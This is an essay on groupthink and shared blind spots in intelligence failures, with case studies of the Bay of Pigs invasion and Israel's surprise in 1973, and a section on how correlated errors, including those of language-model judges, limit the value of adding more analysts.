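# Groupthink, shared blind spots and institutional devil's advocates in intelligence failures

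## What groupthink is, and how it differs from a shared blind spot

Groupthink is a failure of group decision-making in which the members of a close-knit group want agreement so much that they stop appraising the alternatives realistically. The American psychologist Irving Janis introduced the term in 1971. Journalists, officials and scholars have since used it to explain intelligence failures, in which a government's analysts, or the leaders they advise, badly misjudge what an adversary has or is about to do. Several governments have responded to such failures by building disagreement into their procedures, appointing people to argue against the prevailing view or setting a second team to work on the same question.

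Whether that helps depends on what went wrong. In some groups, people have doubts but keep quiet. In others, nobody has doubts, because all the members took the same premise from the same sources or training. Such a group has a shared blind spot, an error its members make independently. This doesn't require pressure to agree, and it can happen among analysts who have never met.

### Janis's theory

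Janis got the idea from an account of the Bay of Pigs landing of 1961, the failed American-backed invasion of Cuba. To look for the same pattern elsewhere, he compared four decisions that ended badly (the landing, the failure to prepare for the attack on Pearl Harbor, the American advance into North Korea in 1950 and the escalation in Vietnam) with two that he thought had gone well, the Marshall Plan for rebuilding Europe and the handling of the Cuban missile crisis in 1962. In *Groupthink*, his first article on the subject, Janis blamed the failures on how the decision-makers behaved as a group rather than on stupidity, since the men who approved the landing were among the ablest in American government.

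Janis thought that groupthink grows with a group's cohesion, whereas ordinary conformity usually weakens when people feel accepted, because they have less reason to fear punishment for speaking out. He proposed that members of a cohesive group absorb the norm of loyalty so thoroughly that they soften their criticism even in their own thoughts, without noticing.

Janis therefore considered cohesion necessary for groupthink, but not sufficient. *Beyond Fiasco*, a critical review (Aldag and Fuller, 1993), lists the other conditions from the 1982 edition of his book. Some are faults of organisation: the group is cut off from outsiders, its leader is not impartial, it has no methodical procedure for making decisions, and its members share a background and an ideology. The rest concern stress: the group faces a serious threat and sees little hope of a better solution than the leader's, and recent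 failures, a very hard task or a moral dilemma have lowered its members' self-confidence.

Four of the eight symptoms Janis described are beliefs. Members think their group is invulnerable and inherently moral, they see the enemy as evil, weak or stupid, and together they rationalise ignoring warnings. At Pearl Harbor, when Admiral H. E. Kimmel's intelligence chief told him that the Navy had lost radio contact with Japan's aircraft carriers, Kimmel jokingly asked whether they could be rounding Diamond Head, the headland at Honolulu. His group was sure that Japan would never dare to attack, because an attack would start a war that Japan was bound to lose.

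The remaining four symptoms concern how the group handles doubt. Members censor themselves, and everyone takes the silence for consent, which produces an illusion of unanimity. Others pressure anyone who does speak up, sometimes in a friendly way. President Johnson, for example, greeted his aide Bill Moyers, who had misgivings about the bombing of North Vietnam, as "Mr. Stop-the-Bombing". Finally, some members appoint themselves "mindguards" and keep unwelcome information away from the leader.

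According to Janis, a group in this state makes decisions with recognisable defects. It considers too few alternatives and too few of its own objectives. It does not re-examine the course it first preferred when new risks appear, and it does not reconsider the courses it rejected. It seeks little expert information, attends mainly to facts that support its preference, and makes no plan for setbacks.

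His remedies follow from the diagnosis, and most later schemes for organised dissent resemble one or another of them:

- The leader stays impartial at the outset and does not announce a preference.
- The leader asks every member to act as a critical evaluator, and accepts criticism of his own judgement.
- Several groups under different leaders work separately on the same question.
- Outside experts attend the meetings in turn and challenge the core members.
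- At least one member plays devil's advocate whenever the group weighs its alternatives.
- After reaching a preliminary consensus, the group holds a "second-chance" meeting, at which everyone airs any doubts that remain.

He also wanted members to consult trusted colleagues, and groups to split into subgroups from time to time and spend a whole session on a rival's warning signals and possible intentions. He acknowledged that open criticism can prolong debate during a crisis when a decision is needed, that it can leave people angry or dejected, and that additional groups make leaks more likely. According to the *Summary of Irving Janis' Analysis of Foreign Policy Case Studies*, an undated digest of his book, Janis called the remedies "prescriptive hypotheses" because he had no research to show that they worked. His main evidence was the missile crisis, in which Kennedy changed the procedure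 but kept nearly the same advisers.

### How well the theory has held up

The theory's fame grew much faster than the research testing it. Turner and Pratkanis (1998), in *Twenty-Five Years of Groupthink Theory and Research*, counted fewer than two dozen empirical studies, or about one a year. None supported the full chain from conditions through symptoms to defective decision-making, and few of the experiments produced the bad decisions that supposedly characterize groupthink.

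Cohesion, which Janis thought indispensable to groupthink, has the least support in tests of his conditions. In an early experiment that Aldag and Fuller describe, Matie Flowers gave student teams a school personnel crisis to resolve. Some teams were made up of acquaintances and others of strangers, and she had trained the leaders either to press for their own solution or to stay open. Teams with open leaders proposed more solutions and used more of the available facts. Whether the members knew each other made no difference. In *Alive and Well after 25 Years*, Esser (1998) reviewed eleven laboratory studies and found weak or no support for cohesion, fairly consistent support for the effect of a directive leader, and some for the lack of a decision procedure. Friends and strangers in a laboratory are a poor stand-in for a president's inner circle, but Esser found the same weak support for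 cohesion in the historical work. In 1992 Philip Tetlock and colleagues compared ten political decisions with ideal patterns of good and bad group process, and found only a weak link between cohesion and the striving for agreement.

Park (2000) reports the most complete single test of the model in *A comprehensive empirical investigation of the relationships among variables*. He filmed 64 four-person groups, measured all 24 variables in the model, and confirmed 2 of Janis's 23 predictions. Aldag (2022) points out in *Groupthink* that seven of the other relationships were statistically significant in the opposite direction to the one Janis predicted.

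Even the eight symptoms may not belong together. In *The Organizational Application of Groupthink and Its Limitations in Organizations*, Choi and Kim (1999) questioned 108 employees in 30 company teams about a crisis each team had been through. Self-censorship, rationalisation and pressure on dissenters clustered together and correlated with defective decision-making (0.44). The senses of invulnerability, morality and unanimity formed a separate cluster, which correlated with better reported team performance (0.47). This positive result is tentative because members rated their own teams and the scale for that cluster was unreliable, but it still casts some doubt on diagnosing groupthink by counting symptoms.

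Historical diagnosis is also difficult because the analyst already knows the outcome. Two American rescue operations, for the crew of the ship *Mayaguez* in 1975 and for the hostages in Iran in 1980, had disappointing outcomes, yet Tetlock's team found more vigilance than groupthink in the decisions behind them. Janis required practically all the symptoms to be present, along with the conditions and the defects, but popular usage has dropped this strict standard. Aldag complains that the word often means no more than whatever a group did before things went wrong. Under that definition, no failure could count against the theory.

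Two narrower claims have better evidence than the full groupthink syndrome, and neither depends on it. Leaders who push a preference narrow the discussion, and careful procedure seems to matter. In 1987, Gregory Herek, Janis and Paul Huth examined American decisions in 19 international crises and found that decisions with more procedural defects had worse outcomes.

### Four ways for a group to miss the truth

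In 1989, Clark McCauley reanalyzed Janis's cases to ask whether group members had really believed what they agreed to. Esser reports that McCauley found compliance in the Bay of Pigs and Vietnam decisions, where members agreed in public but disagreed in private. In the other cases, including Pearl Harbor, he found that members had come to believe what they agreed to. These two failures need very different remedies. They should also be distinguished from two others, in which the doubter is absent from the group or speaks up but loses the argument.

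1. Doubts exist, and the people who have them do not voice them.
2. Nobody doubts, because everyone shares the premise.
3. People outside the room have doubts, and the group keeps them or their objections out.
4. Someone voices the doubt to those who decide, and they overrule it.

A real case can fit more than one of these, and Janis's account of the 1961 decision has examples of at least three. Decades later, it can be hard to tell whether someone kept quiet about a doubt or sincerely agreed, when the main evidence of the doubt is that person's own memoir. Leaders have to overrule somebody on most hard questions, and doing so is a mistake only when the doubter was right.

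A devil's advocate is a person, unit or AI agent with the assignment of arguing against the prevailing view, whatever the advocate believes. Silence is the condition it suits best. One spoken objection destroys the appearance of unanimity, and those who privately agree with it no longer have to go first. (Whether an assigned objection has that effect on real people is a matter for experiment.)

A devil's advocate has a much harder task with a shared blind spot than with a silent group, because he has to discover a doubt that nobody yet has, rather than draw out one that somebody is keeping quiet. He probably comes from the same service and has read the same reports, so he is liable to attack the conclusion but overlook the same premise his colleagues did. He might still find it if his instructions make him build the best possible case for the opposite conclusion.

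When doubters have been excluded from the discussion, the obvious cure is to include them. A devil's advocate can substitute for them only if he has the access and authority to collect their objections and take them to the people deciding. When the leader has already heard an objection and rejected it, having another person repeat it changes little by itself. A rule requiring the leader to answer the objection might do more.

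Two other remedies are red teams and competitive analysis. A red team plays the adversary, or attacks a plan or assessment, to expose its weaknesses. One could have helped Kimmel's staff, who in Janis's telling never tried to see the situation as Japan's leaders saw it. In competitive analysis, two or more teams work separately on the same question, using the same evidence. American intelligence agencies use "alternative analysis" as the general name for all methods that test or oppose the main assessment.

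### Why more analysts do not cure a shared error

Consulting more analysts is a natural way to compensate for individual mistakes. This works well when their errors are independent, because one analyst's overestimate tends to cancel another's underestimate, but it works badly when their errors are correlated.

Suppose that N equally accurate analysts estimate some quantity, say the number of missiles an adversary has. Each analyst's error has variance σ², which measures how widely it scatters around zero. The error correlation, written ρ, is the degree to which any two of them err on the same questions in the same direction: 0 if their errors are unrelated, 1 if they always make the same error. To get the variance of the total error, add up the N separate variances and then a term ρσ² for each of the N(N − 1) ordered pairs of analysts. Dividing by N² gives the variance of their average:

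σ²(1 + (N − 1)ρ) / N

For n independent analysts the variance would be σ²/n. Setting the two equal and solving for n gives the effective number, the number of independent judges that the group is worth:

N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

Twenty analysts count as 20 when ρ = 0, but as 20/10.5, or about 1.9, when ρ = 0.5. With ρ = 0.5, a hundred analysts would count as 1.98, and adding more could not raise the figure above 2, because the formula approaches 1/ρ as N grows.

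| Error correlation ρ | Effective number of 20 analysts | Ceiling for any number of analysts |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | none |
| 0.1 | 6.9 | 10 |
| 0.2 | 4.2 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 1.9 | 2 |
| 0.9 | 1.1 | 1.1 |

Writing the same variance as ρσ² + (1 − ρ)σ²/N shows why. The second term is the private part of the error, which shrinks with averaging. The first is the common part, which does not depend on N. A false premise that every analyst holds belongs to the common part, so having twenty analysts sign an assessment does not reduce the error it causes.

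Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, derived such bounds for information sources in general and called them "remarkably low". The same limit has now been found in language models used to grade other models' answers. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured an average ρ of 0.21 among ten such judges, which makes them worth about 3.5 independent judges. The nine in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) were worth about 2.2. Repeated estimates from a single small model are even more correlated, with a ρ of about 0.9 on most of the question sets in *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026).

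The effective number describes the average of many estimates, and Hossain and colleagues warn that it does not predict how often a majority vote will be right. They found that when errors concentrate in one part of a group, the measured correlation can fall even as the majority's decisions get worse.

Lowering ρ means finding judges who err differently, and they may be less accurate. When Hossain and colleagues added five less accurate models to a panel of six leading ones, the effective number on one benchmark doubled from 1.9 to 3.8, and the majority vote rose slightly, from 90.0% to 91.5% correct. Three of the leading models voting alone got 93.3%, although their effective number was only 1.4.

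## The Bay of Pigs, 1961

On 17 April 1961, about 1,400 Cuban exiles armed and trained by the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) landed at the Bay of Pigs, on Cuba's south coast, to overthrow Fidel Castro. Castro's forces defeated them within three days. Janis made President Kennedy's decision to approve the invasion his leading example of groupthink, relying heavily on the memoirs of Kennedy's aides. The American government has since released many of the meeting records and the CIA's internal investigation, so researchers can now check his interpretation against them.

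### From a guerrilla campaign to a landing

Lyman Kirkpatrick, the CIA's Inspector General, interviewed about 125 of its employees after the defeat and reconstructed the plan's history in *Survey Report by CIA Inspector General Kirkpatrick, October 1961*. In March 1960, President Eisenhower had approved a much smaller plan, in which agents would slowly build up guerrilla bands inside Cuba at a cost of $4.4 million. By November, Soviet-bloc arms had strengthened Castro's army, his police were rounding up agents, and the CIA had switched to training an invasion force. The CIA eventually spent more than $46 million. Kennedy inherited the project in January 1961 from Allen Dulles, the CIA's director, and Richard Bissell, who ran its covert operations.

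Bissell wanted to land near Trinidad, a port close to the Escambray mountains, the traditional refuge of Cuban insurgents. The State Department's *Summary of Print Volume X* says the Joint Chiefs of Staff gave this plan "a fair chance of ultimate success" if Cubans rallied to the invaders within two days. If they didn't, the brigade could retreat to the mountains, which made the plan more acceptable to Kennedy. But he thought the landing too conspicuous, and on 11 March he told the CIA to find a version that made the American role less obvious.

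The CIA produced a new plan in four days. It moved the landing to the Bay of Pigs, about 100 miles west of Trinidad, where an airstrip meant that air support could appear to come from inside Cuba. The area was also thinly populated swamp. The Chiefs called the new plan feasible but preferred Trinidad, and they warned that few Cubans might be able to reach the invaders. Kennedy then asked for the ships to be well offshore before dawn. He approved the revised plan on 16 March, keeping the right to cancel until 24 hours before the landing.

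The landing now had to start a revolt without drawing so much attention that Washington couldn't disown it. The invaders had also lost their escape route, because some eighty miles of swamp separated the beach from the Escambray. On 29 March Kennedy asked whether a beaten force could still disperse and fight as guerrillas, and Bissell replied that it would have to be withdrawn. Yet the board of inquiry that General Maxwell Taylor led for Kennedy found that belief in the guerrilla option had greatly influenced the president and his senior officials. The Joint Chiefs said they had believed in it too. Perhaps Bissell's brief answer wasn't enough to change an assumption everyone had held since February.

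On 15 April exile pilots bombed Castro's airfields but destroyed only part of his air force. On the evening of the 16th, Kennedy cancelled a second strike planned for the next dawn, on the advice of Dean Rusk, the secretary of state. Bissell and Dulles's deputy, General Charles Cabell, protested to Rusk, who offered to let them speak to the president. They declined, and Rusk inferred that the strikes were not vital. Yet earlier that evening the project's chiefs had told Bissell that cancellation would mean disaster. In the morning Castro's remaining planes sank two supply ships, and by 19 April the brigade had no ammunition left.

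Laykó's *Causes of the Bay of Pigs invasion's failure* (2017) treats the cancelled strike as the decisive error. Kirkpatrick had already rejected that argument, noting that Castro arrested tens of thousands of suspects immediately after the first strike, which left few people free to revolt. Even a secure beachhead would have held at most 1,500 men, hemmed in by swamp and facing an army of 32,000 and a militia of 200,000.

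### Who doubted, and what they did about it

Several of Kennedy's civilian advisers objected to the plan from the start. In February, Arthur Schlesinger, a historian on the White House staff, warned him in *Memorandum From the President's Special Assistant (Schlesinger) to President Kennedy* that the world would blame the United States however well it disguised its part. Rusk raised the political dangers on 28 January, and on 18 February he argued for delay, against Bissell, at the White House. Thomas Mann, the assistant secretary of state for Latin America, opposed the plan in writing. McGeorge Bundy, the national security adviser, passed Mann's and Bissell's papers to Kennedy with a note that the A-Mark Foundation quotes: "Since I think you lean toward Mann's view, I have put Bissell on top."

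Objections became fewer as the landing approached. Schlesinger signed the government's public case against Castro, dated 3 April (reprinted by McGraw Hill). Chester Bowles, Rusk's deputy, argued in a memorandum that the government should not go ahead "simply because we are wound up and cannot stop" (reproduced as *A U.S. Diplomat Expresses Misgivings About the Bay of Pigs Invasion*). Robert Amory, then the CIA's head of analysis, later said that Rusk had suppressed Bowles, that Rusk himself "didn't say anything", and that Schlesinger kept quiet until the very end. If Amory is right, Rusk's silence must have come after February.

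On 4 April Kennedy invited an outsider, Senator William Fulbright, to a meeting on the plan. Fulbright spoke against it, but the other advisers present supported it. This is some evidence against the idea that one spoken objection will lead silent doubters to speak up. However, Fulbright was a visitor, and he came less than two weeks before the landing. A colleague who had been objecting since February might have had more effect.

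A telegram of 13 April from Colonel Jack Hawkins, a Marine, largely settled Kennedy's own doubts. Hawkins reported that the brigade was ready and that he shared its leaders' confidence. He was also the project's paramilitary chief, so Kennedy's reassurance came from the man who had organised the assault.

### Janis's reading

Janis's model of self-censorship was Schlesinger, who objected freely on paper but, by his own regretful account, asked only a few timid questions in the Cabinet Room. Janis also identified two mindguards, Robert Kennedy and Rusk. Kennedy, the president's brother and attorney general, took Schlesinger aside at a party and told him not to press his objections further. Rusk failed to pass on the objections of three people outside the circle: Bowles, the government's information chief Edward R. Murrow, and Roger Hilsman, who ran the State Department's intelligence bureau.

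This describes the last few weeks well, but the earlier ones less well. A group affected by groupthink doesn't re-examine its preferred course, whereas Kennedy kept demanding reassessments. These mostly concerned a single risk, exposure, and each one made the landing less visible and weaker. Dulles described Kennedy as "surrounded by doubting Thomases among his best friends" in private notes that Vandenbroucke found among Dulles's papers (*The "Confessions" of Allen Dulles*). He thought there were enough doubters to blunt the attack but too few to stop it.

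Dulles also admitted in the same notes that he and his colleagues never challenged Kennedy's insistence on a quiet landing that would still set off a revolt, because an argument might have made him more opposed to the action they needed. They expected him to authorise whatever it took once the operation was in trouble. Dulles drafted this in the mid-1960s, angry at two of Kennedy's aides for blaming the CIA in print, and his published defence would have been gentler on everyone in the agency. But he had little reason to invent this detail, since it counts against him. Vandenbroucke also quotes Bissell separately conceding that nobody had made clear to the president how the new landing site affected the guerrilla option. Dulles and his colleagues kept quiet to get the plan approved, not out of loyalty to the group, and a warmer invitation to speak up would not have changed that.

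### The analysts nobody asked

The whole plan depended on the judgement that a landing would set off an uprising in Cuba. Amory supervised the CIA staff whose job was to make such political judgements, and Sherman Kent, who worked under him, wrote the formal estimates. Both also had experience with landings. According to *The Worst Covert Action of All* (2008), a review of a later history of the invasion, Amory had commanded an amphibious regiment in the Pacific, and Kent had directed much of the intelligence work for the Allied landings in North Africa in 1942.

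Bissell kept the agency's analytical side out of the operation. Amory said in *Robert Amory, Jr. Oral History Interview* (1966) that this was because operations traditionally belonged to the covert side alone and because Bissell, a personal friend, wanted full control. Bissell borrowed a few of Amory's technical experts and swore them to secrecy, though some told Amory roughly what was going on. Amory was the agency's duty officer on the Sunday before the landing, but when he asked Dulles what to do if anything came up, Dulles told him it was none of his business. So Amory read the cables from places like Uruguay and Nigeria, then went home and played five sets of tennis.

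The State Department's analysts were also excluded. Hilsman recalled in his memoirs that when he learned of the plan and asked to have his bureau study it, Rusk refused on grounds of secrecy.

Four officers in the project's paramilitary section, working under Hawkins, assessed the chances of an uprising. They interpreted intelligence from the whole government for the invasion plans they were helping to prepare. Kirkpatrick thought they could not have been objective, and that an uninvolved senior specialist should have done the work. He found that the agency had no intelligence to suggest that many Cubans would join the invaders or be able to reach them. The planning paper of 11 March had mentioned about 1,200 guerrillas. A month later the figure was nearly 7,000 "insurgents", which he took to mean potential insurgents, or simply civilians who disliked Castro. The latest studies by the government's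 analysts, meanwhile, gave clear warning that the operation needed a calm reappraisal.

One of their conclusions did reach Kennedy, but Bissell interpreted it for him. Kent's office had estimated that Castro's hold on Cuba was getting stronger, which seems like a reason to expect no uprising. But according to Amory, Bissell repeatedly used the estimate to tell the president that it was now or never.

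A CIA historian, in a study available from the National Security Archive, called Kirkpatrick's survey a thinly veiled attempt to blame the failure on Bissell and, through him, on Dulles. Bissell's office wrote a point-by-point rebuttal. The National Security Archive (2026) reports that Dulles's successor, John McCone, burned most of the twenty or so copies of the survey. Kirkpatrick spread the blame more widely in *Memorandum from CIA Inspector General Kirkpatrick to CIA Director McCone*, where he faulted the government as a whole for underestimating what overthrowing Castro would take. On the exclusion of the analysts, though, Amory's first-hand testimony supports Kirkpatrick.

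### Kramer's reassessment

In 1998 Roderick Kramer, a social psychologist at Stanford, re-examined the Bay of Pigs and Vietnam decisions using declassified documents, oral histories and memoirs that had appeared since Janis wrote. He concluded that Janis had overstated the influence of small-group dynamics. He argued that Kennedy weighed his options mainly by their political consequences, anxious to avoid political losses and damage to his reputation, and that the advisers' wish to preserve their cohesion mattered much less.

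A good deal of evidence supports him. Cancelling would have meant abandoning a project begun by Eisenhower, a popular general, and sending home some 1,500 angry exiles who would talk about it publicly. Bissell, whose memoirs Laykó cites, thought Kennedy's qualms were about politics rather than the chances of success. The group was also not very cohesive. Kennedy had been president for twelve weeks, and Dulles, Bissell and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs had all served under Eisenhower. Amory was sure that a team that had worked together for a year and a half would have stopped the plan, but Janis's emphasis on cohesion would suggest roughly the opposite.

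A defender of Janis can reply that political fear explains Kennedy's reluctance to cancel but not Schlesinger's silence. Schlesinger had no election to win, and he had already put his objection in writing. The political calculation was also a poor one: as Kirkpatrick pointed out, cancellation would have been embarrassing, but defeat was more so. Kennedy could prefer to go ahead only if he overrated the odds of success or of keeping the American role hidden, and the unchallenged discussion around him may have helped him do both. Finally, many of Kramer's sources are the recollections of people with reputations to protect. (So were many of Janis's.)

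I find the first reply the strongest, but it supports only part of the theory. Members of a group that has barely met can censor themselves out of deference to a president who seems to have made up his mind. Laykó still finds groupthink in the case, but weakens the argument by counting Kennedy's rejection of military advice as a symptom. A leader who hears advice and rejects it has a different problem. *Groupthink, Bay of Pigs, and Watergate Reconsidered* (1998) offers another group explanation, a "runaway norm" by which members outdo one another in aggression against an enemy. By Bowles's account, Robert Kennedy turned on anyone who urged caution in the angry meetings after the defeat. The runaway norm fits those meetings better than the weeks before the defeat, when the president kept scaling the plan down.

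### Which kind of failure it was

A shared blind spot is the weakest explanation for the Bay of Pigs, because many people had doubts. Kennedy repeatedly heard the political objection from Schlesinger, Rusk, Mann and Fulbright, and overruled it. Silence better explains what went wrong in the final meetings and when Bissell and Cabell chose not to telephone Kennedy.

But the most important premise was that there would be an uprising, and the failure there was that the analysts best qualified to test it were never asked. Their written estimates make it reasonable to infer that they would have objected, but this is only an inference. Amory knew of no one in the CIA who opposed the operation beforehand, and most of his analysts didn't know about it. A devil's advocate in the Cabinet Room could have asked for evidence that an uprising would happen, but he would have needed the authority to ask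 Kent rather than Bissell.

### October 1962

Kennedy changed his methods before the missile crisis of October 1962, when American reconnaissance aircraft photographed Soviet nuclear missile sites in Cuba. According to Janis's book, Kennedy told his advisers to consider the whole problem as generalists instead of speaking for their departments. He appointed Robert Kennedy and his counsel, Theodore Sorensen, as the group's critics and ordered them to pursue every weak point. Before the Bay of Pigs, by contrast, Robert Kennedy had told Schlesinger to drop the subject. Outside experts joined the discussions. The advisers split into subgroups, which drafted rival cases for a blockade and an air strike and then criticised each other's papers. The president also stayed away from some sessions, partly to let people talk more freely and partly because a sudden change in his public schedule would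 have alerted Moscow.

A less famous change came closer to correcting the fault of 1961. McCone began asking Amory's analysts, before any large covert operation, how many supporters the agency really had in the country and whether they could bring down its government.

The group chose a blockade, and the Soviet Union withdrew the missiles. Most of the advisers were the same as in 1961, so a simple difference in talent cannot explain the different outcome. But too much else had changed for the comparison to show that the new procedure worked. Kennedy had been president for 21 months and had learned to distrust confident briefings. He had photographs, whereas in 1961 he had only a guess about Cuban opinion, and he was under no pressure from a half-finished operation to make a decision. The outcome also depended on Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, and on a private assurance, unknown to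 most of the advisers, about American missiles in Turkey. The reforms also had not prevented the surprise. In September, Kent's office had judged, over McCone's objection, that the Soviet Union was unlikely to put such missiles in Cuba.

Beckner (2012), in *Decision-Making during National Security Crisis*, adds Kennedy's decisions on Vietnam to the comparison and finds that much the same men returned to poor decision-making after their success. She associates the weaker decisions with more signs of groupthink, but she already knew the outcomes of all three cases when she looked for those signs.

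## The Yom Kippur War, 1973, and Israel's devil's advocate unit

On 6 October 1973, the Jewish fast of Yom Kippur, Egypt attacked Israeli forces across the Suez Canal while Syria attacked them on the Golan Heights. Israel recovered and won the war in 19 days, but more than 2,600 of its soldiers died. Most of its army were reservists, so the country's defence depended on military intelligence, known by the Hebrew acronym Aman, warning the government early enough to call them up. Unlike the CIA's analysts, who were not consulted about the Bay of Pigs, Aman's analysts were consulted constantly. They had plenty of information about the Egyptian and Syrian preparations but still rated war as improbable until a few hours before it began.

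### The Conception

Their reasoning rested on a theory that Israelis later called the Conception. It can be set out as an argument with four premises:

1. Egypt wants to retake much of the Sinai Peninsula, which Israel captured in 1967, so any war it starts will be a large one.
2. Egypt will not start a large war until it can offset the Israeli Air Force, which requires advanced strike aircraft or missiles that can hit targets deep inside Israel.
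3. The Soviet bloc has not yet supplied Egypt with these weapons in working order.
4. Syria will not go to war without Egypt.

The conclusion that neither country would attack soon followed from the premises, which had good evidence behind them. Much of it came from Ashraf Marwan, a son-in-law of Egypt's late president Nasser and a spy for the Mossad, Israel's foreign intelligence service. Events also seemed to support the theory. Nasser's successor, Anwar Sadat, proclaimed 1971 the "year of decision" but did not go to war. In 1972 he sent most of his Soviet military advisers home, which made Egypt look weaker. In the spring of 1973 the Israeli army went on alert against an attack that Aman's director, Eli Ze'ira, considered unlikely, and no attack came. That made Ze'ira look right, although historians disagree about whether Egypt had intended to go to war in May.

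The premise about a large war failed because Sadat decided during 1972 to fight a limited one with the weapons he already had. His army would take a strip of Sinai under the protection of improved air defences, and he expected the shock to start a diplomatic process to recover the rest. From then on, Aman could not learn when he would attack by watching for new aircraft and missiles. Zvi Zamir, the Mossad's director, later claimed that he had passed on information about the new strategy, but Ze'ira denied it.

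### How the warnings came to fit

Egypt had announced an exercise for early October, and it had held exercises before. Aman's analysts therefore attributed the build-up along the canal to the exercise, even though some details did not fit one well, such as permission for soldiers to break the Ramadan fast. They attributed the Syrian build-up to fear of Israel, whose pilots had shot down a dozen Syrian fighters in September. Each explanation made the other more believable. Late that month King Hussein of Jordan secretly met the prime minister, Golda Meir, and warned her of an attack. But Aman assumed that Syria would not fight without Egypt and believed that Egypt was only exercising, so it largely discounted his warning.

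On the night of 4 October, Aman intercepted messages showing that the families of Soviet advisers were leaving Syria. Ze'ira later testified that this had troubled him because he could find no clear explanation. Perhaps the Soviets expected an Israeli strike, or had quarrelled with the Syrians. A research paper from the last days before the war described the military preparations at length but kept the judgement that war was of "low probability".

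On the night before the war, Marwan told Zamir in London that the attack would come the next day. His warning finally persuaded the government to mobilise. Aman's leaders remained unsure, and a paper their research department wrote within hours of the attack still defended the Conception. Marwan had raised false alarms before, which made him easier to doubt.

Some contrary evidence may never have reached the analysts' files. In *7 October*, Bar (2024) recalls a 1980 conversation with Yoel Ben-Porat, who had commanded Aman's signals intelligence unit during the war and later searched for the raw reports that contradicted the Conception. Ben-Porat told him that most of these reports had never entered the files, because analysts had judged them unreliable. Ben-Porat was a bitter critic of the analysts, so he is not a neutral witness. But if he was right, the files would have made the Conception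 look better supported than it was, even to an analyst who reviewed them carefully.

American intelligence made the same mistake. *Instituting Devil's Advocacy in IC Analysis after the Arab-Israeli War of October 1973* (Marchio, 2023) reproduces a CIA report of 3 October that attributed the Syrian deployment to fear of Israel. On the day of the attack, the CIA still judged in a bulletin that war made little sense for Egypt and would be "suicidal" for Syria's president. The agreement between the two governments was weak confirmation because their errors were far from independent. American analysts knew how confident the Israelis were, and both assumed that Sadat would fight only if he expected a military victory.

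### The people who saw it coming

Still, many Israeli officers did expect war. The best known is Lieutenant Benjamin Siman-Tov, an intelligence officer in the army's Southern Command, which faced Egypt. In papers dated 1 and 3 October, he argued that the exercise could be cover for an attack. His superior, David Gedaliah, accepted headquarters' view and left them out of the command's reports. Ze'ira learned of the papers only after the war.

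Hagai Mann, the intelligence officer of Northern Command, concluded that the Syrians were preparing for war. Rami Luntz, the head of naval intelligence, concluded the same about the Egyptian navy. Neither man could see all of Aman's most secret material, and Mann didn't know about Hussein's meeting with Meir. This probably helped them, because they based their judgments on what the ships and tanks were doing, while the research department started from what its excellent sources had told it about Egyptian strategy. Secrecy had accidentally lowered the error correlation in the formula for the effective number.

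Aman then failed to use this advantage, because these assessments did not reach its leaders. Some people closer to the top also had doubts, including the head of the research department's Syrian branch, a section head in its Egyptian branch, and Ben-Porat, but none of them changed the official estimate. So the men who wrote the estimate shared a blind spot that did not extend to the whole intelligence service.

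Aman's monopoly on national estimates made this much more dangerous. The Mossad collected intelligence but had no formal responsibility for analysing it, and its director was a rival of Ze'ira's. An officer who failed to persuade Aman's research department could not turn to another body that wrote estimates for the cabinet. Ministers did see some raw reports, particularly Marwan's, but Shlomo Gazit, who succeeded Ze'ira, thought they had come to depend on Marwan and would not believe war was imminent until he said so.

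### The Agranat Commission and the dispute over blame

Meir's government appointed a commission of inquiry under Shimon Agranat, the president of the Supreme Court. Its first report, in April 1974, blamed the failure of warning chiefly on Aman's stubborn adherence to the Conception. It called for the removal of Ze'ira, his head of research Arieh Shalev, the Egyptian branch chief Yona Bendmann, Gedaliah, and the army's chief of staff. It cleared Meir and her defence minister, Moshe Dayan, of direct responsibility, which caused such public anger that Meir soon resigned.

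The commission recommended stronger analysis outside Aman, a mechanism for criticism inside it, and an intelligence adviser to the prime minister. It said much less about how the analysts had reasoned.

Scholars have argued ever since about why Israeli intelligence failed to foresee the attack. Early studies treated 1973 as a classic strategic surprise, in which a shared theory determined how everyone interpreted the evidence. Shlaim (1976), in *Failures in National Intelligence Estimates*, looked for the cause in institutions. An organisation that has adopted a policy, he argued, selects the people and reports that favour it, and then receives still more favourable reports. Zvi Lanir, an Israeli theorist of surprise, blamed the way analysts at Aman, Israel's military intelligence directorate, generalised from accumulated facts. That method works for counting tanks but is poor at revealing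 that an enemy has changed his mind.

Uri Bar-Joseph, the leading historian of the surprise, puts much more weight on individuals, above all Ze'ira. He and the psychologist Arie Kruglanski argued that Ze'ira had a strong need for "cognitive closure", meaning that he wanted a definite answer and disliked reopening a question. Colleagues described Ze'ira as authoritarian and less tolerant of conflicting assessments than his predecessor.

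The strongest evidence for this view is Ze'ira's handling of what Israelis call the "special means of collection". Many details are still secret, but they appear to have been battery-powered listening devices planted inside Egypt. Ben-Porat had assured Meir in 1972 that they would reveal preparations for an attack, and both the leadership and Ze'ira regarded them as an insurance policy. Ze'ira told the commission that these sources would give him an unambiguous sign if his analysts were wrong.

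It is hard to fault the procedure of holding a theory while keeping ready an independent test that can refute it. But Ze'ira declined to switch the devices on until a few days before the war, and then allowed them only a few hours, because using them risked losing them and he didn't think an attack was coming. They picked up nothing unusual. Ministers took the lack of alarming reports as reassurance, and Bar-Joseph maintains that Ze'ira let his superiors believe the devices were switched on when they were not. Ze'ira denied holding them back, and another Israeli intelligence veteran, Amos Gilboa, sees no special lesson in the episode.

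The two explanations are more compatible than the dispute suggests. Ze'ira kept the listening devices off because he believed the theory, so the one instrument meant to check it went unused. His conduct can't explain why American analysts were wrong, or why Gedaliah suppressed Siman-Tov's papers without any instruction from him. But a less certain director might have listened for a week, and what he heard might have discredited the shared premise. A devil's advocate would have been useful only if he had been entitled to know whether the devices were on.

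### More agencies, and no adviser

After the war, Israel set up analysis departments in the Mossad, the Foreign Ministry and the Shin Bet, its domestic security service. According to Bar, the Mossad and Shin Bet departments could take their own estimates and raw intelligence directly to political leaders. The army's regional commands also became responsible for producing assessments to compete with Aman's, which gave officers in Mann's position a recognised role.

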